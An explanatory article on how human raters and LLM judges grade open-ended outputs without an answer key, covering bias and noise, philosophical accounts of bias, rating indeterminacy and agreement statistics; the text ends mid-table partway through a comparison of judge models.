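# Grading open-ended outputs without an answer key: less bias or correct verdicts?

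## What does a grader do when there is no answer key?

Grading means giving a piece of work a verdict, which may be a score, a label, or a ranking against another piece of work. Teachers grade essays, scientists grade one another's grant applications, and companies that build chatbots grade the chatbots' replies. The grader may be a person (a human rater) or a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, prompted or trained to score text (an LLM judge).

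*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces 80 questions for testing chatbots. One is to find f(2) when f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14. The answer is 32 − 18 − 14 = 0, and a short program could check a response against it. Another is to write an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. There is no single correct post, so programs that compare an output's wording with a model answer are of little use.

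Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to say to a friend whose mother has just died. One reply offers a few plain words and help with meals, and another suggests asking the friend what her mother was like. A grader can have good reasons for preferring either, and there is no ground truth (an independent record of the right verdict) to settle the matter. A panel scoring a research proposal has a different problem. The work does not exist yet, so the panel is partly forecasting, and its forecast can be checked only if the project is funded. In all these cases the verdict should track the quality of the output, but that quality is latent, which means graders have to infer it. Whether a single right verdict exists is a separate question.

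### Three forms of grading

In the simplest form of grading, the grader gives a single score. Under the *Simplified Peer Review Framework* of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reviewers score a research proposal from 1 to 9 for its importance and again for its rigor and feasibility. They also give an overall impact score for how likely the project is to have a sustained, powerful influence on its field. At the panel meeting, according to NIH's *Reviewer Guide*, the assigned reviewers state their preliminary overall scores and then explain the main reasons for them. An LLM judge does something similar when given a prompt that contains written instructions and the output to be graded. A typical prompt, in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), instructs the judge to give its reasoning and then a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

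Single scores require only one reading of each output, but they depend on the grader applying the scale consistently. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores may miss subtle differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

In pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two outputs, or declares a tie, instead of scoring each on a scale. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on paid professional work, experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabeled pieces of work against each other, and each comparison took over an hour on average. An LLM judge receives the task and both outputs, marked A and B, and returns a letter. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 outputs to 4,950 for 100. A preference also doesn't show whether either output was good.

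A rubric breaks the verdict into smaller ones. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each, with an average of 11.4 criteria according to *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026). Some criteria are worth positive points, and those that describe faults are worth negative points. A human rater marks each criterion met or not met, and an LLM judge does the same with a separate call for each. The prompt, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces, instructs the judge to decide whether the criterion is met, "and not whether the response is good or not". So a good reply should get a "false" on a criterion that describes a fault.

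A rubric moves much of the judgment from the grader to the person who writes it. Suppose a rubric for a question about panic attacks gives 5 points for asking about chest pain and takes away 6 for advising the user to stop a prescribed medicine. A reply that does both scores −1. The grader makes two fairly narrow decisions, because the rubric's writer has already decided how much the bad advice outweighs the good question.

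Evaluators often mix these forms. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which estimates the economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, an LLM judge uses a rubric and the source files to compare an AI system's work with an expert's. The wording of the instructions matters enough that Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, treat the judge as the model plus the rubric, so the same model with a new rubric counts as a new grader.

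### Bias, noise and the error equation

All of these graders make two kinds of mistakes. Systematic bias is error in the same direction each time. A teacher who marks every essay a little too harshly has it, and so do many LLM judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, found large differences in severity between judges, similar to those among untrained people. Noise is error that varies from one verdict to the next and averages out. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe software developers who estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days. Their two estimates differed by 71% on average.

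The word "bias" has two meanings, which causes much confusion. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak that bias can mean an average error or a psychological mechanism that inclines a person to a certain mistake. A grader can have the first without the second, since one who has misread the scale may score everything two points too low without being prejudiced.

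A prior assumption is something a grader believes before reading, such as that this applicant runs a distinguished laboratory or that good answers tend to be long. Prior assumptions can produce systematic bias, but they can also be true.

Bias and noise add up in a simple way. Call the right score T and the grader's verdict X, and measure error by squaring the gap between them and averaging over many verdicts. The result is the mean squared error:

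$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

This is because each error X − T is the sum of a fixed part b, which is the bias, and a varying part u, which averages zero. The square of b + u is b² + 2bu + u². Over many verdicts, the middle term averages zero because u does, leaving b² plus the average of u². That average is the variance, or the square of the standard deviation. Kahneman calls the standard deviation noise, so he writes the same equation as bias squared plus noise squared.

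Suppose an essay deserves 6 out of 10. Grader A always gives it 7, so the bias is 1, the variance is 0, and the mean squared error is 1. Grader B gives it 4 half the time and 8 the other half. B's verdicts average 6, so B has no bias, but the variance is 4 and so is the mean squared error. A school that replaced A with B to get rid of bias would get less accurate marks.

This holds for single verdicts. If B grades the essay four times independently and the school takes the average, the variance drops to 4/4 = 1 and B does as well as A. After sixteen gradings it is 0.25. A's error is still 1 after a thousand gradings. Averaging repeated gradings reduces noise but not bias, which is one good reason to worry more about bias when there are thousands of verdicts.

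The equation also leaves out how the grades are used and how graders are assigned. If A grades the whole class and only the order of the essays matters, the extra point does no harm because every essay gets it. A preference for long essays would do harm because it raises only some of the grades. Whether an error counts as bias also depends on whether it repeats from essay to essay. If the school assigns the essays at random to twenty teachers, some a point generous and some a point harsh, A's extra point becomes a matter of chance for each pupil. Kahneman calls this variation across interchangeable judges system noise, and it was the kind of noise he and his co-authors cared about most.

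For pairwise verdicts there is usually no numerical gap to square, and correctness is just the share of comparisons the grader gets right.

### What repeated grading can show

Bias is defined relative to the true score, T, whereas variance can be computed without it. This difference causes most of the difficulty in grading without an answer key.

Laboratories face the same asymmetry and have standard names for it. *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), from the international standards body ISO, defines trueness as the closeness of the average of many results to the true value, and precision as the closeness of the results to one another. Accuracy covers both. ISO says it adopted "trueness" partly because doctors and lawyers, among others, objected to "bias". Precision "does not relate to the true value", so a panel whose members all give an essay 7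 is perfectly precise whether the essay deserves a 7 or a 4.

Kahneman and colleagues use the example of a shooting target seen from the back, where there is no bull's-eye. You can still see whether the shots cluster or scatter, but not whether a tight cluster landed in the right place. In what Kahneman calls a noise audit, a company gives the same realistic case to many employees who do the same job and looks at the spread of their answers. Executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but they found a difference of about 55 percent, without needing to know the correct price for any case.

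ISO distinguishes two extremes of precision, and both have a counterpart in grading. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same operator measures the same item again shortly afterwards with the same equipment, as when one grader rereads an essay the same afternoon. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when the laboratory, operator and equipment all change, which is more like asking ten graders. Using ten graders can show that one of them scores a point below the rest. But that gap is relative to the group's average, not the true value, as ISO notes for a single laboratory, so the harsh grader may be right.

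Measuring trueness requires a reference value. ISO accepts several kinds: a value based on scientific principles, a certified value, a consensus value, or, when none of these is available, the average of a specified set of measurements. Essays and advice have no reference value based on scientific principles. A panel of experts can offer something like a consensus value, but people often use the average of the graders' scores instead. Any bias that all the graders share then becomes part of the reference, so comparing scores with the reference won't reveal it.

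Psychologists and educational testers use "reliability" to mean how far repeated or parallel verdicts on the same output agree, which corresponds roughly to precision. The experts in *GDPval* agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Both figures include agreement that would arise by chance, which statisticians have formulas to correct for, and neither is the share of verdicts that were right.

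Validity is how far verdicts measure what they are meant to measure. A program that scores essays by counting words is perfectly reliable, but it is not a valid measure of how well the writer argues. In *LLJ Cards*, a set of guidelines for using LLM judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) draw on measurement theory to argue that validity and reliability are properties of how scores are interpreted in a particular context, not of the test itself. They object that researchers often treat an LLM judge as permanently validated and use it on new tasks without checking. A judge that does well on book reviews may do poorly on summaries that doctors will act on.

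### Two aims

People who design grading give graders two kinds of instruction, often together. One is to keep prior assumptions out. Search Engine Land reported in December 2019 that Google had added guidance telling the human raters who assess its search results not to base ratings on personal opinions or preferences. Zheng and colleagues told their LLM judges to disregard the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. One reason to reduce bias is fairness, since authors have some claim to be judged on their work and not on who they are. There are also practical reasons. An organization can hide names and shuffle the order of answers without knowing the right score, and any bias it fails to remove will keep favoring the same kind of output for as long as the grader is in use.

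The other aim is to get the verdict right, using whatever knowledge helps. People rely on verdicts to decide which project to fund or whether medical advice is safe, and a wrong verdict serves them badly even if the grader was impartial. Graders are useful largely because of what they already know. A physician spots a dangerous dose because she already has firm beliefs about doses. Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect in a small test on ten math questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt. It failed in 6 trials when the prompt had it solve the problem first, and in 3 when the prompt included a reference answer. All three prompts contained the same warnings about order, length and names, so the improvement came from having an answer to check against. The test was tiny,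 though, and it used math questions, which have an answer key, unlike open-ended outputs.

Reducing bias and reaching correct verdicts often call for the same thing. Hiding the name on an essay, for example, removes little information relevant to grading it. The two aims conflict when a prior assumption is informative. A reviewer may know that an applicant's laboratory has completed several difficult projects. That is some evidence that it will complete this one, but such knowledge also lets famous laboratories rely on their reputation. After complaints that reputation, good or bad, was unduly influencing its reviews, NIH stopped giving investigators and their institution a numerical score, starting with applications due from January 2025. Reviewers now state only whether the expertise and resources are sufficient for the proposed work, and they still take that into account in the overall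 score.

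## Is there a correct verdict to aim for?

Whether there is a correct verdict depends on what would make it correct. It may be a fact that the grader can't see, or the agreement that well-qualified judges would reach. Or several verdicts may be reasonable, or there may be nothing to get right except following a fair procedure.

Whether there is a correct verdict on a chatbot's reply about a new medicine depends on what is being judged. The dose it recommends is either safe or unsafe. Experienced doctors and editors largely share standards for judging whether its explanation is clear. Its tone may suit one patient and irritate another. If two replies are equally good and an evaluator must name a single winner, the evaluator can choose at random.

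### A hidden fact

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men known for judging wine. One tastes wine from a large cask and calls it good, apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also calls it good, but he tastes iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather strap. Both men had detected something real, and polling the bystanders would have given the wrong answer no matter how many there were.

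Many grading questions have a factual answer, such as whether a summary contains a claim that is missing from the original document, or whether a proposed experiment would work. For these questions, a correct verdict is one that matches the fact. Apart from its value as fairness, reducing bias is useful only if it brings verdicts closer to that fact, and it may not, because an impartial process can still be wrong. A biased process can also be right by luck. A reviewer for Public Discourse imagines a pollster who interviews a thousand people in one small Californian city, which happens to be perfectly representative of the United States.

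### What qualified judges would agree on

Most questions about good writing have no answer key. Hume thought that beauty lies in the reader's feelings, not in the object. Although this seems to make all opinions equally good, he pointed out that nobody believes they are when one writer is far better than another. A person who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would sound as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as a mountain.

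Hume's solution was to define "the true standard of taste and beauty" as the joint verdict of true critics. Such critics have good sense and delicate taste, have practice in judging many works and comparing them with one another, and are free from prejudice.

The two aims partly overlap here. Freedom from prejudice is one of Hume's five qualifications for a critic, so a prejudiced panel's agreement doesn't count toward the standard at all. But a critic needs the other four as well, so an LLM judge that never sees the author's name still fails Hume's test if it can't notice a subtle flaw in an argument.

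Hume's impartial critic still relies on prior knowledge. To judge a speech written for another country or century, he has to adopt its audience's point of view, including their prejudices. Practice also gives him expectations. Hume observes that florid, superficial writing often pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome, and an experienced reader knows this before starting another florid essay. So Hume would have a critic set aside the assumption that his friends write well, but keep much of what he has learned about writing.

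Good critics are hard to identify. If they are the people who like good books, we need to know which books are good before we can pick the critics. Hume replied that whether someone has good sense and lacks prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. He also relied on time, because envy and fashion fade. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. That test is too slow for companies that release a new chatbot every few months. Hume's method for silencing a bad critic is more practical. It involves getting him to accept a principle in examples where he feels its force, then showing that it applies to the case he misjudged. Evaluators do something similar when they try out a grader on clear cases before trusting it with hard ones.

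Hume's old-fashioned terminology invites conflicting readings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics*. One open question is whether the critics' verdict makes a work good or only reveals that it is. Hume says the two wine tasters would have had equally fine palates if nobody had emptied the cask, which suggests that good critics detect something. In that case, all the best critics could in principle be wrong about an essay, which would be impossible if their verdict were what made it good. Either way, the standard is not simply the average opinion of whichever graders were available.

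### Several reasonable verdicts

Hume also thought his standard had limits, because some differences in taste come from temperament, or from the customs of an age and country, and are "entirely blameless on both sides". A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and readers differ over whether they like prose concise or rich. Hume thought it pointless to look for a standard that would settle these preferences, and it seems just as pointless to look for one that would settle which of the two replies about the grieving friend is better.

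A correct verdict is then any verdict within the reasonable range. Graders can still be wrong, for instance by preferring a reply that suggests telling the friend to cheer up. Bias is harder to identify because it may appear only in the pattern of verdicts. Suppose an LLM judge compares a thousand pairs of equally reasonable replies from two chatbots and picks the longer one every time. None of its verdicts is a mistake, yet together they make the wordier chatbot look far better than the other. Hume similarly argued that a critic can't help having a favorite style, but is wrong to approve of that style alone and condemn the rest.

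### Nothing beyond a fair procedure

The political philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), distinguished between procedures by asking whether we can say what the right result is without mentioning the procedure. In a criminal trial we can: the court should convict the defendant only if he is guilty. But no set of rules guarantees that result, so a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. Rawls called this imperfect procedural justice. (Dividing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose is his example of a perfect procedure, since it reliably produces equal shares.)

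In a fair lottery, by contrast, nobody deserves to win, and whoever does win is the right winner because the draw was honest. Rawls called this pure procedural justice, in which "there is no independent criterion for the right result". A funder with money for one more project might draw lots between two proposals that its reviewers can't choose between. The funder can get this decision wrong only by running the draw badly, by rigging it or leaving out a name, so its whole task is to keep bias out.

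Rawls was writing about how a society shares out benefits and burdens, not about marking essays, but the distinction carries over. Most grading resembles the trial, where a fair process can still reach the wrong verdict. An evaluator who hides the names, shuffles the order and applies one rubric to everyone can't conclude from this that the result is right. As in the lottery, a fair process is enough to break a tie between equally good answers, but an answer that recommends a dangerous dose is wrong however fairly it was graded.

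### Does bias presuppose a standard?

It is hard to call a grader biased without some idea of how an unbiased grader would behave. Thomas Kelly's *Bias* (2022) builds a theory on this idea, describing bias as a "systematic departure from a [genuine] norm or standard of correctness" (quoted in Johnson 2024, *Varieties of Bias*). A judge who assumes that defendants of one race are probably guilty is biased on this account, because her mistakes follow a pattern. Scattered mistakes, such as a court's occasional conviction of an innocent person because of faulty evidence, don't count as bias.

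If Kelly is right, a charge of bias always presupposes a standard, but the accuser doesn't have to know the right verdict. Kelly thinks many biases are failures to treat like cases alike. If a grader gives an essay 8 under one name and 6 under another, something has gone wrong whatever the essay deserves. This is also why a lottery can be biased even though it has no right winner.

But to apply symmetry, someone has to decide which cases are alike. Two copies of an essay with different names on them clearly are alike, but an answer and a longer version with an extra example are alike only if the example adds nothing. Deciding whether it does requires a view about quality.

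Kelly also accepts that people who disagree about the right answer will tend to disagree about who is biased. If experts score a batch of essays two points below an LLM judge, they will conclude the judge is lenient, while someone who trusts the judge will conclude the experts are harsh. He even argues that we are often rationally required to think that people who disagree with us are biased, even if we know nothing about how they reached their views.

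Philosophers have raised several objections to the theory. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, for example, imagines a basketball referee who misunderstands one rule. When a defender slides into the path of the player with the ball, the defender has committed the foul, but this referee always calls it on the attacker. He makes this mistake equally often for both teams. His errors are systematic, so by Kelly's definition he is biased, though most of us would call him incompetent. Kelly discusses similar cases, such as a person who always makes the same mistake in long division. He defends his definition as an "explication", the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for a sharpened version of an everyday concept, and says that an explication may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer replies that people who keep committing the same logical fallacy aren't biased for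 that reason, and that calling them biased departs too far from ordinary usage to count as marginal.

The objection seems fair as a point about the everyday word. It matters less for grading, where we need only say that the referee, like a uniformly harsh teacher, follows the norm of treating everyone alike but breaks the norm of applying the rules correctly.

The reviewer's other main objection concerns misleading evidence. People once had good grounds for believing that the sun goes around the earth. They were wrong but not biased, since they believed what their evidence supported. According to the reviewer, Kelly seems committed to calling them biased because they departed from a norm of accuracy. The proposed fix is to treat truth as the goal of belief and fitting the evidence as the norm.

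A panel might give a research proposal a high score because its fabricated pilot data look sound. With the reviewer's repair, the panel counts as unbiased even though its score is wrong. It needs better evidence, and neither hiding the applicant's name nor adding reviewers who see the same data will help. If the panel makes the same mistake with every skilled fabricator, a statistician will still call the error bias, so a fair-minded panel can have a large systematic error.

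Kelly's defense against counterexamples also relies on a distinction between a pejorative and a neutral sense of "bias". A bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time is biased in the neutral sense. Antony (2022) treats the neutral sense, in which a bias is simply a tendency, as fundamental. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that the distinction can't support Kelly's defense, and doubts that the word has a neutral sense at all. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), rejects the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse.

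Statistical usage supports Kelly, since statisticians will call a method biased and still recommend it. But Berker's suspicion is relevant to research on LLM judges. Readers may take "length bias" to be a fault even when researchers have shown only that a judge tends to prefer longer answers, some of which are better.

Johnson defends a rival theory in which bias isn't bad by definition. On her functional account, a bias is an assumption that goes beyond the evidence and narrows the conclusions when the evidence fits several. For example, a shaded circle could be a bump or a dent, and people see one or the other because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. That is usually true on land, but the opposite assumption would work better for a deep-sea creature lit from below. In her example of a harmful bias, an open sexist, an evaluator who sincerely believes in equality, and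 a program trained on the records of past successful students all reject a woman's application to study mathematics. Their inner workings differ, but all three go from her sex to the conclusion that she is unsuitable.

If Johnson is right, no grader can forecast a research project's success without bias, because the proposal alone never settles whether the project will succeed. Graders then couldn't remove all bias and should instead ask which assumptions to keep. Kelly replies that many of the clearest cases of bias aren't best understood this way. Their dispute is partly about what "bias" should mean. Both can object to the three rejections, and both can allow a physician to use what she knows about doses.

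An essay on Read the Sequences puts truth first and defines a bias as a particular kind of obstacle to it. This approach works well for the wine cask, but less well for two good replies to a grieving friend, where there may be no single truth for a bias to obstruct.

### Rating indeterminacy

People who test LLM judges usually assume that each output has one right label. They collect verdicts from several human raters, take the most common one as the "gold label", and count how often the judge matches it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when this assumption is false. Rating indeterminacy means that a rater could consider more than one verdict on an output reasonable or correct.

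Raters can disagree for several reasons. They may lack context, since the same comment can be an insult in one community and a joke in another. The property being rated may be vague, and *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper, gives "stereotype" as an example. Or raters may understand both the comment and the definition and still disagree.

The usual instructions hide all this by using forced choice, where a rater must pick one option even if two seem fine. The alternative is to ask for every option the rater considers reasonable, which gives a "response set". If the options are "toxic" and "not toxic", the response set can be "toxic" alone, "not toxic" alone, or both.

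An earlier version of the study, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, breaks forced-choice ratings down into three ingredients. The first is what raters would endorse if they took care, written θ*. Next comes error, such as a lapse of attention, which a table of probabilities E describes. Finally, raters who think several options reasonable have to choose one, and a second table F describes how they do it. The share of raters who pick each option is then

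$$O = F(E\theta^*)$$

Suppose 100 people read a sarcastic comment. If they all read carefully, 30 would accept only "toxic", 30 only "not toxic", and 40 would accept either. But 10 of those 40 read in a hurry and miss the nasty interpretation, so they accept only "not toxic". Now 30 people accept only "toxic", 40 only "not toxic", and 30 either. Forced choice makes those last 30 pick one label. Suppose 10 pick "toxic" and 20 pick "not toxic". The final record is 40 votes for "toxic" and 60 for "not toxic".

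| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judgment (θ*) | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| After error (Eθ*) | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| After forced choice (O) | 40 | 60 | – |

The gold label is "not toxic", but 70 of the 100 would have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable description if they had considered it carefully. A website whose policy is to hide any comment that at least half of careful readers could reasonably call toxic should hide this one. An LLM judge that answers "toxic" therefore follows the policy but fails the usual test of matching the gold label.

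No one can tell from the votes alone which answers each person would accept, either. Another 100 people, of whom 40 accept only "toxic" and 60 only "not toxic", would produce the same 40–60 split without anyone making an error or having to pick between two acceptable answers. Under the same policy, the comment would stay up. Guerdan and colleagues proved that even when raters make no errors, forced-choice votes are enough to identify the response sets only if the task is "fully specified", meaning that the rater has a separate option for each possible set. Here, raters would need a third button for "either is reasonable" and an instruction to use it whenever it applies.

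The published study covered 11 real rating tasks and 9 commercial LLMs. In the worst case, the judge selected by the standard forced-choice method performed 31% worse than the one selected using response sets. The earlier version, which used five LLMs and one set of online comments, reported 34%. In an example on Guerdan's code page for the study, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under the standard method.

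Simulations in the earlier version help explain why. Careless errors by human raters did less damage to the choice of judge than forced choice did, even when 30% of ratings contained an error. These errors affect the human labels used to test every judge, so they tend not to change how the judges rank. Forced choice also affects the judges' own answers. If humans who could go either way mostly answer "not toxic" and an LLM in the same position mostly answers "toxic", the LLM scores lower because of a difference unrelated to its understanding of the comment. Specifying the task fully may also reduce the number of ratings needed. In the simulations, one rating per output on a fully specified task led to judges as good as three ratings per output on an underspecified one.

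The method's mathematics assumes that all raters make errors at the same rate and resolve open cases in the same way, which is doubtful if, say, younger and older readers habitually settle on different answers. The method also measures LLM judges against human opinion. If the bystanders at the wine cask had filled in response sets, most would presumably have left out leather and iron, and the method would have favored an LLM judge that did the same.

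Somebody also has to choose the threshold. It was one half in the example, but a website for children might hide a comment if one reader in ten could reasonably call it toxic. Guerdan and colleagues treat this choice as a policy decision, so two websites could use the same careful ratings of a comment and correctly reach opposite decisions about it.

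## How is a grader's consistency measured, and what does it miss?

Even after a website decides which kinds of comments to hide, it needs a grader that gives the same comment the same verdict each time. Evaluators have four main measures of consistency. Repeat-test agreement compares a grader's verdicts on the same items at different times, while Cohen's kappa compares two graders. Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation also handle larger panels and numerical scores.

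### Asking the same grader again

Repeat-test agreement is the share of outputs that a grader gives the same verdict when grading them a second time. Measuring it requires only a second round of grading, but the grader has to judge each output anew. A teacher who remembers last week's marks will tend to repeat them. A company that runs a language model may store its replies and send back an old one, so evaluators switch this storage off.

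A judge that always picks the first of two answers will have 100% repeat-test agreement, because it returns the same verdict whenever it sees the same pair in the same order. That result is worthless, since the content of the answers has no effect on the verdict. The bias shows up only when the two answers are swapped, because the judge's preference then reverses on every pair.

Real LLM judges are less steady than that. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, then picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model should always take the most likely word. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each on 29 tasks, at the default temperature of 1. The flip rate is the share of trials that differ from the judge's most frequent verdict, so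 a judge that picks one answer 43 times out of 50 has a flip rate of 14%.

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. On about half the tasks the judges rarely changed their verdict, and on a few they were close to guessing. One reasoning task reached 56%, meaning the most frequent verdict came up in only 44% of the trials, which was possible because the judge could also declare a tie. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of these flips may be due to the order rather than chance.

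Taking the majority verdict over repeated trials makes a judge more consistent. A majority of 11 trials matched the 50-trial majority 95% of the time on average, though the 15 least stable tasks needed 15 trials to reach 90%. Yagubyan counts verdicts that go against the majority as incorrect, but the majority is only the judge's usual answer, which may itself be wrong.

Numerical scores vary more. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) used 5,000 prompts to test 12 judges, which scored each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The steadiest judges gave their own most frequent score 70–80% of the time, and the least steady did so 40–50% of the time. One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If it assigns 60% to a score of 8 and 40% to a 7, the answer gets 7.6 every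 time. For most of the judges tested, this method was at least as good at identifying the preferred answer as having the model pick a score.

Setting the temperature to zero also helps, but it doesn't make judges repeatable. The flip rates of Yagubyan's two judges fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero and found flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7% across the judges. The likely cause is rounding differences that depend on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time, though Ayyagari didn't test this.

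Flipped verdicts matter less when there are many verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs, yet when Ayyagari used it to rank ten chatbots, the same ones made the top three, the top five and so on in every run. Changing the judge changed the results more than repeating the test did. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of chatbots where one was expected to beat the other. Twelve of these expectations held in every run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held with every judge that tested them.

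### Correcting for chance

Two graders can agree often without reading anything. If each calls 90% of replies acceptable at random, both will say "acceptable" 81% of the time and "unacceptable" 1% of the time, for 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa takes out this chance-level agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both graders assigned labels at random, each using every label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

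Suppose a doctor and an LLM judge each label 100 replies to medical questions:

| | Judge: acceptable | Judge: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor: acceptable | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Doctor: unacceptable | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

They agree on 85 of the 100 replies, so p_o is 0.85. By chance, both would say "acceptable" with probability 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 and "unacceptable" with probability 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275, so p_e is 0.225 + 0.275 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

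Now suppose most of the replies are good. The doctor and the judge both accept 80 and both reject 5, with the same 15 disagreements as before. Agreement is still 85%, but chance agreement rises to 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, and kappa falls to 0.07/0.22 = 0.32. The drop makes sense because the judge now accepts half of the replies the doctor rejected. The drop also means that kappas from batches with different mixes of good and bad outputs are hard to compare.

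Kappa requires two sets of verdicts on the same outputs, in the same categories. It detects a judge that always picks the first answer. If human raters prefer the first answer half the time, that judge agrees with them on 50% of pairs, the rate expected by chance, so its kappa is 0. But kappa doesn't show which of two graders is right, and if one grader always gives the same verdict, kappa is 0 even when the two agree on most outputs.

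Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran into this problem in *Reliability without Validity* when they used RewardBench, a set of paired answers in which one is known to be preferred. The standard software always put the preferred answer first. A judge that picked the first answer in 95% of pairs would then have observed and chance agreement of 0.95, and so a kappa of 0. Every judge had a kappa of 0, however good it was, while a judge that always picked the first answer would have had a perfect raw score. Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the order of the answers to get a meaningful kappa.

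### Numerical scores and larger panels

Kappa in its basic form counts a 7 against an 8 as a full disagreement, no better than a 1 against a 10. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of the gap into account:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the average disagreement between scores for the same output, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole batch. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference. Suppose two teachers give one essay 7 and 8, and another essay 3 and 4. The squared difference within each essay is 1, so D_o is 1. The six possible pairs among the four scores have squared differences of 1, 16, 9, 25, 16 and 1, so D_e is 68/6, or about 11.3. Alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e = 1 − 1/11.3 = 0.91, although the teachers never gave an essay the same mark.

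Alpha works with any number of graders, even if some of them skip some outputs. But it depends only on the differences between scores. If both teachers had marked everything two points lower, alpha would still be 0.91, so it doesn't measure severity that all the graders share.

The intraclass correlation answers a similar question with variances. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between outputs}}{\text{variance between outputs} + \text{variance within outputs}}$$

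where the variance within outputs is the spread of scores that the same output receives. It requires several scores per output, from several graders or from several runs of one. Yagubyan had the two OpenAI models score each answer 50 times from 1 to 10 and found intraclass correlations of 0.58 and 0.77. Across both judges, 45% of the variance was within outputs. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, far larger than the average gap between the two competing answers, which was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

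These figures depend on the answers as well as on the judges. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, with average scores above 9, so scores varied little between outputs. The variance within outputs was 0.36. In a more mixed batch with a variance of 4 between outputs, the same variance within outputs would make the figure 4/(4 + 0.36) = 0.92.

The variance between outputs is the variance in the judge's average scores, whatever its cause. Yagubyan also describes it as genuine differences in quality, but the program that scores essays by counting words would have an intraclass correlation of 1.

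Some published reliability figures are for a panel's average score rather than one grader's scores. If one grader's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k similar graders is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). The average of nine graders with a mediocre reliability of 0.5 each has a reliability of 0.9. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.996 for the average of nine human raters. Those raters' individual scores were also unusually similar, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters.

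### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues applied several of these measures together to 21 LLM judges from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgments at temperature zero. They used three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with the preferences of human experts, JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs.

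Exact match is the share of comparisons on which the judge gives the same verdict as the benchmark's label. On MT-Bench, exact match ranged from 79% to 85%, while kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. With both measures on a 100-point scale, exact match exceeded kappa by an average of 38.6 points on MT-Bench, about 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

The table shows five of the judges, with their rank among the 21 in brackets. Repeat reliability is Krippendorff's alpha across several runs on MT-Bench. A position bias of 0 means a judge picks the first answer half the time when given every pair in both orders.

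| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench | Repeat reliability | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) | 0.958 | 0.004 |
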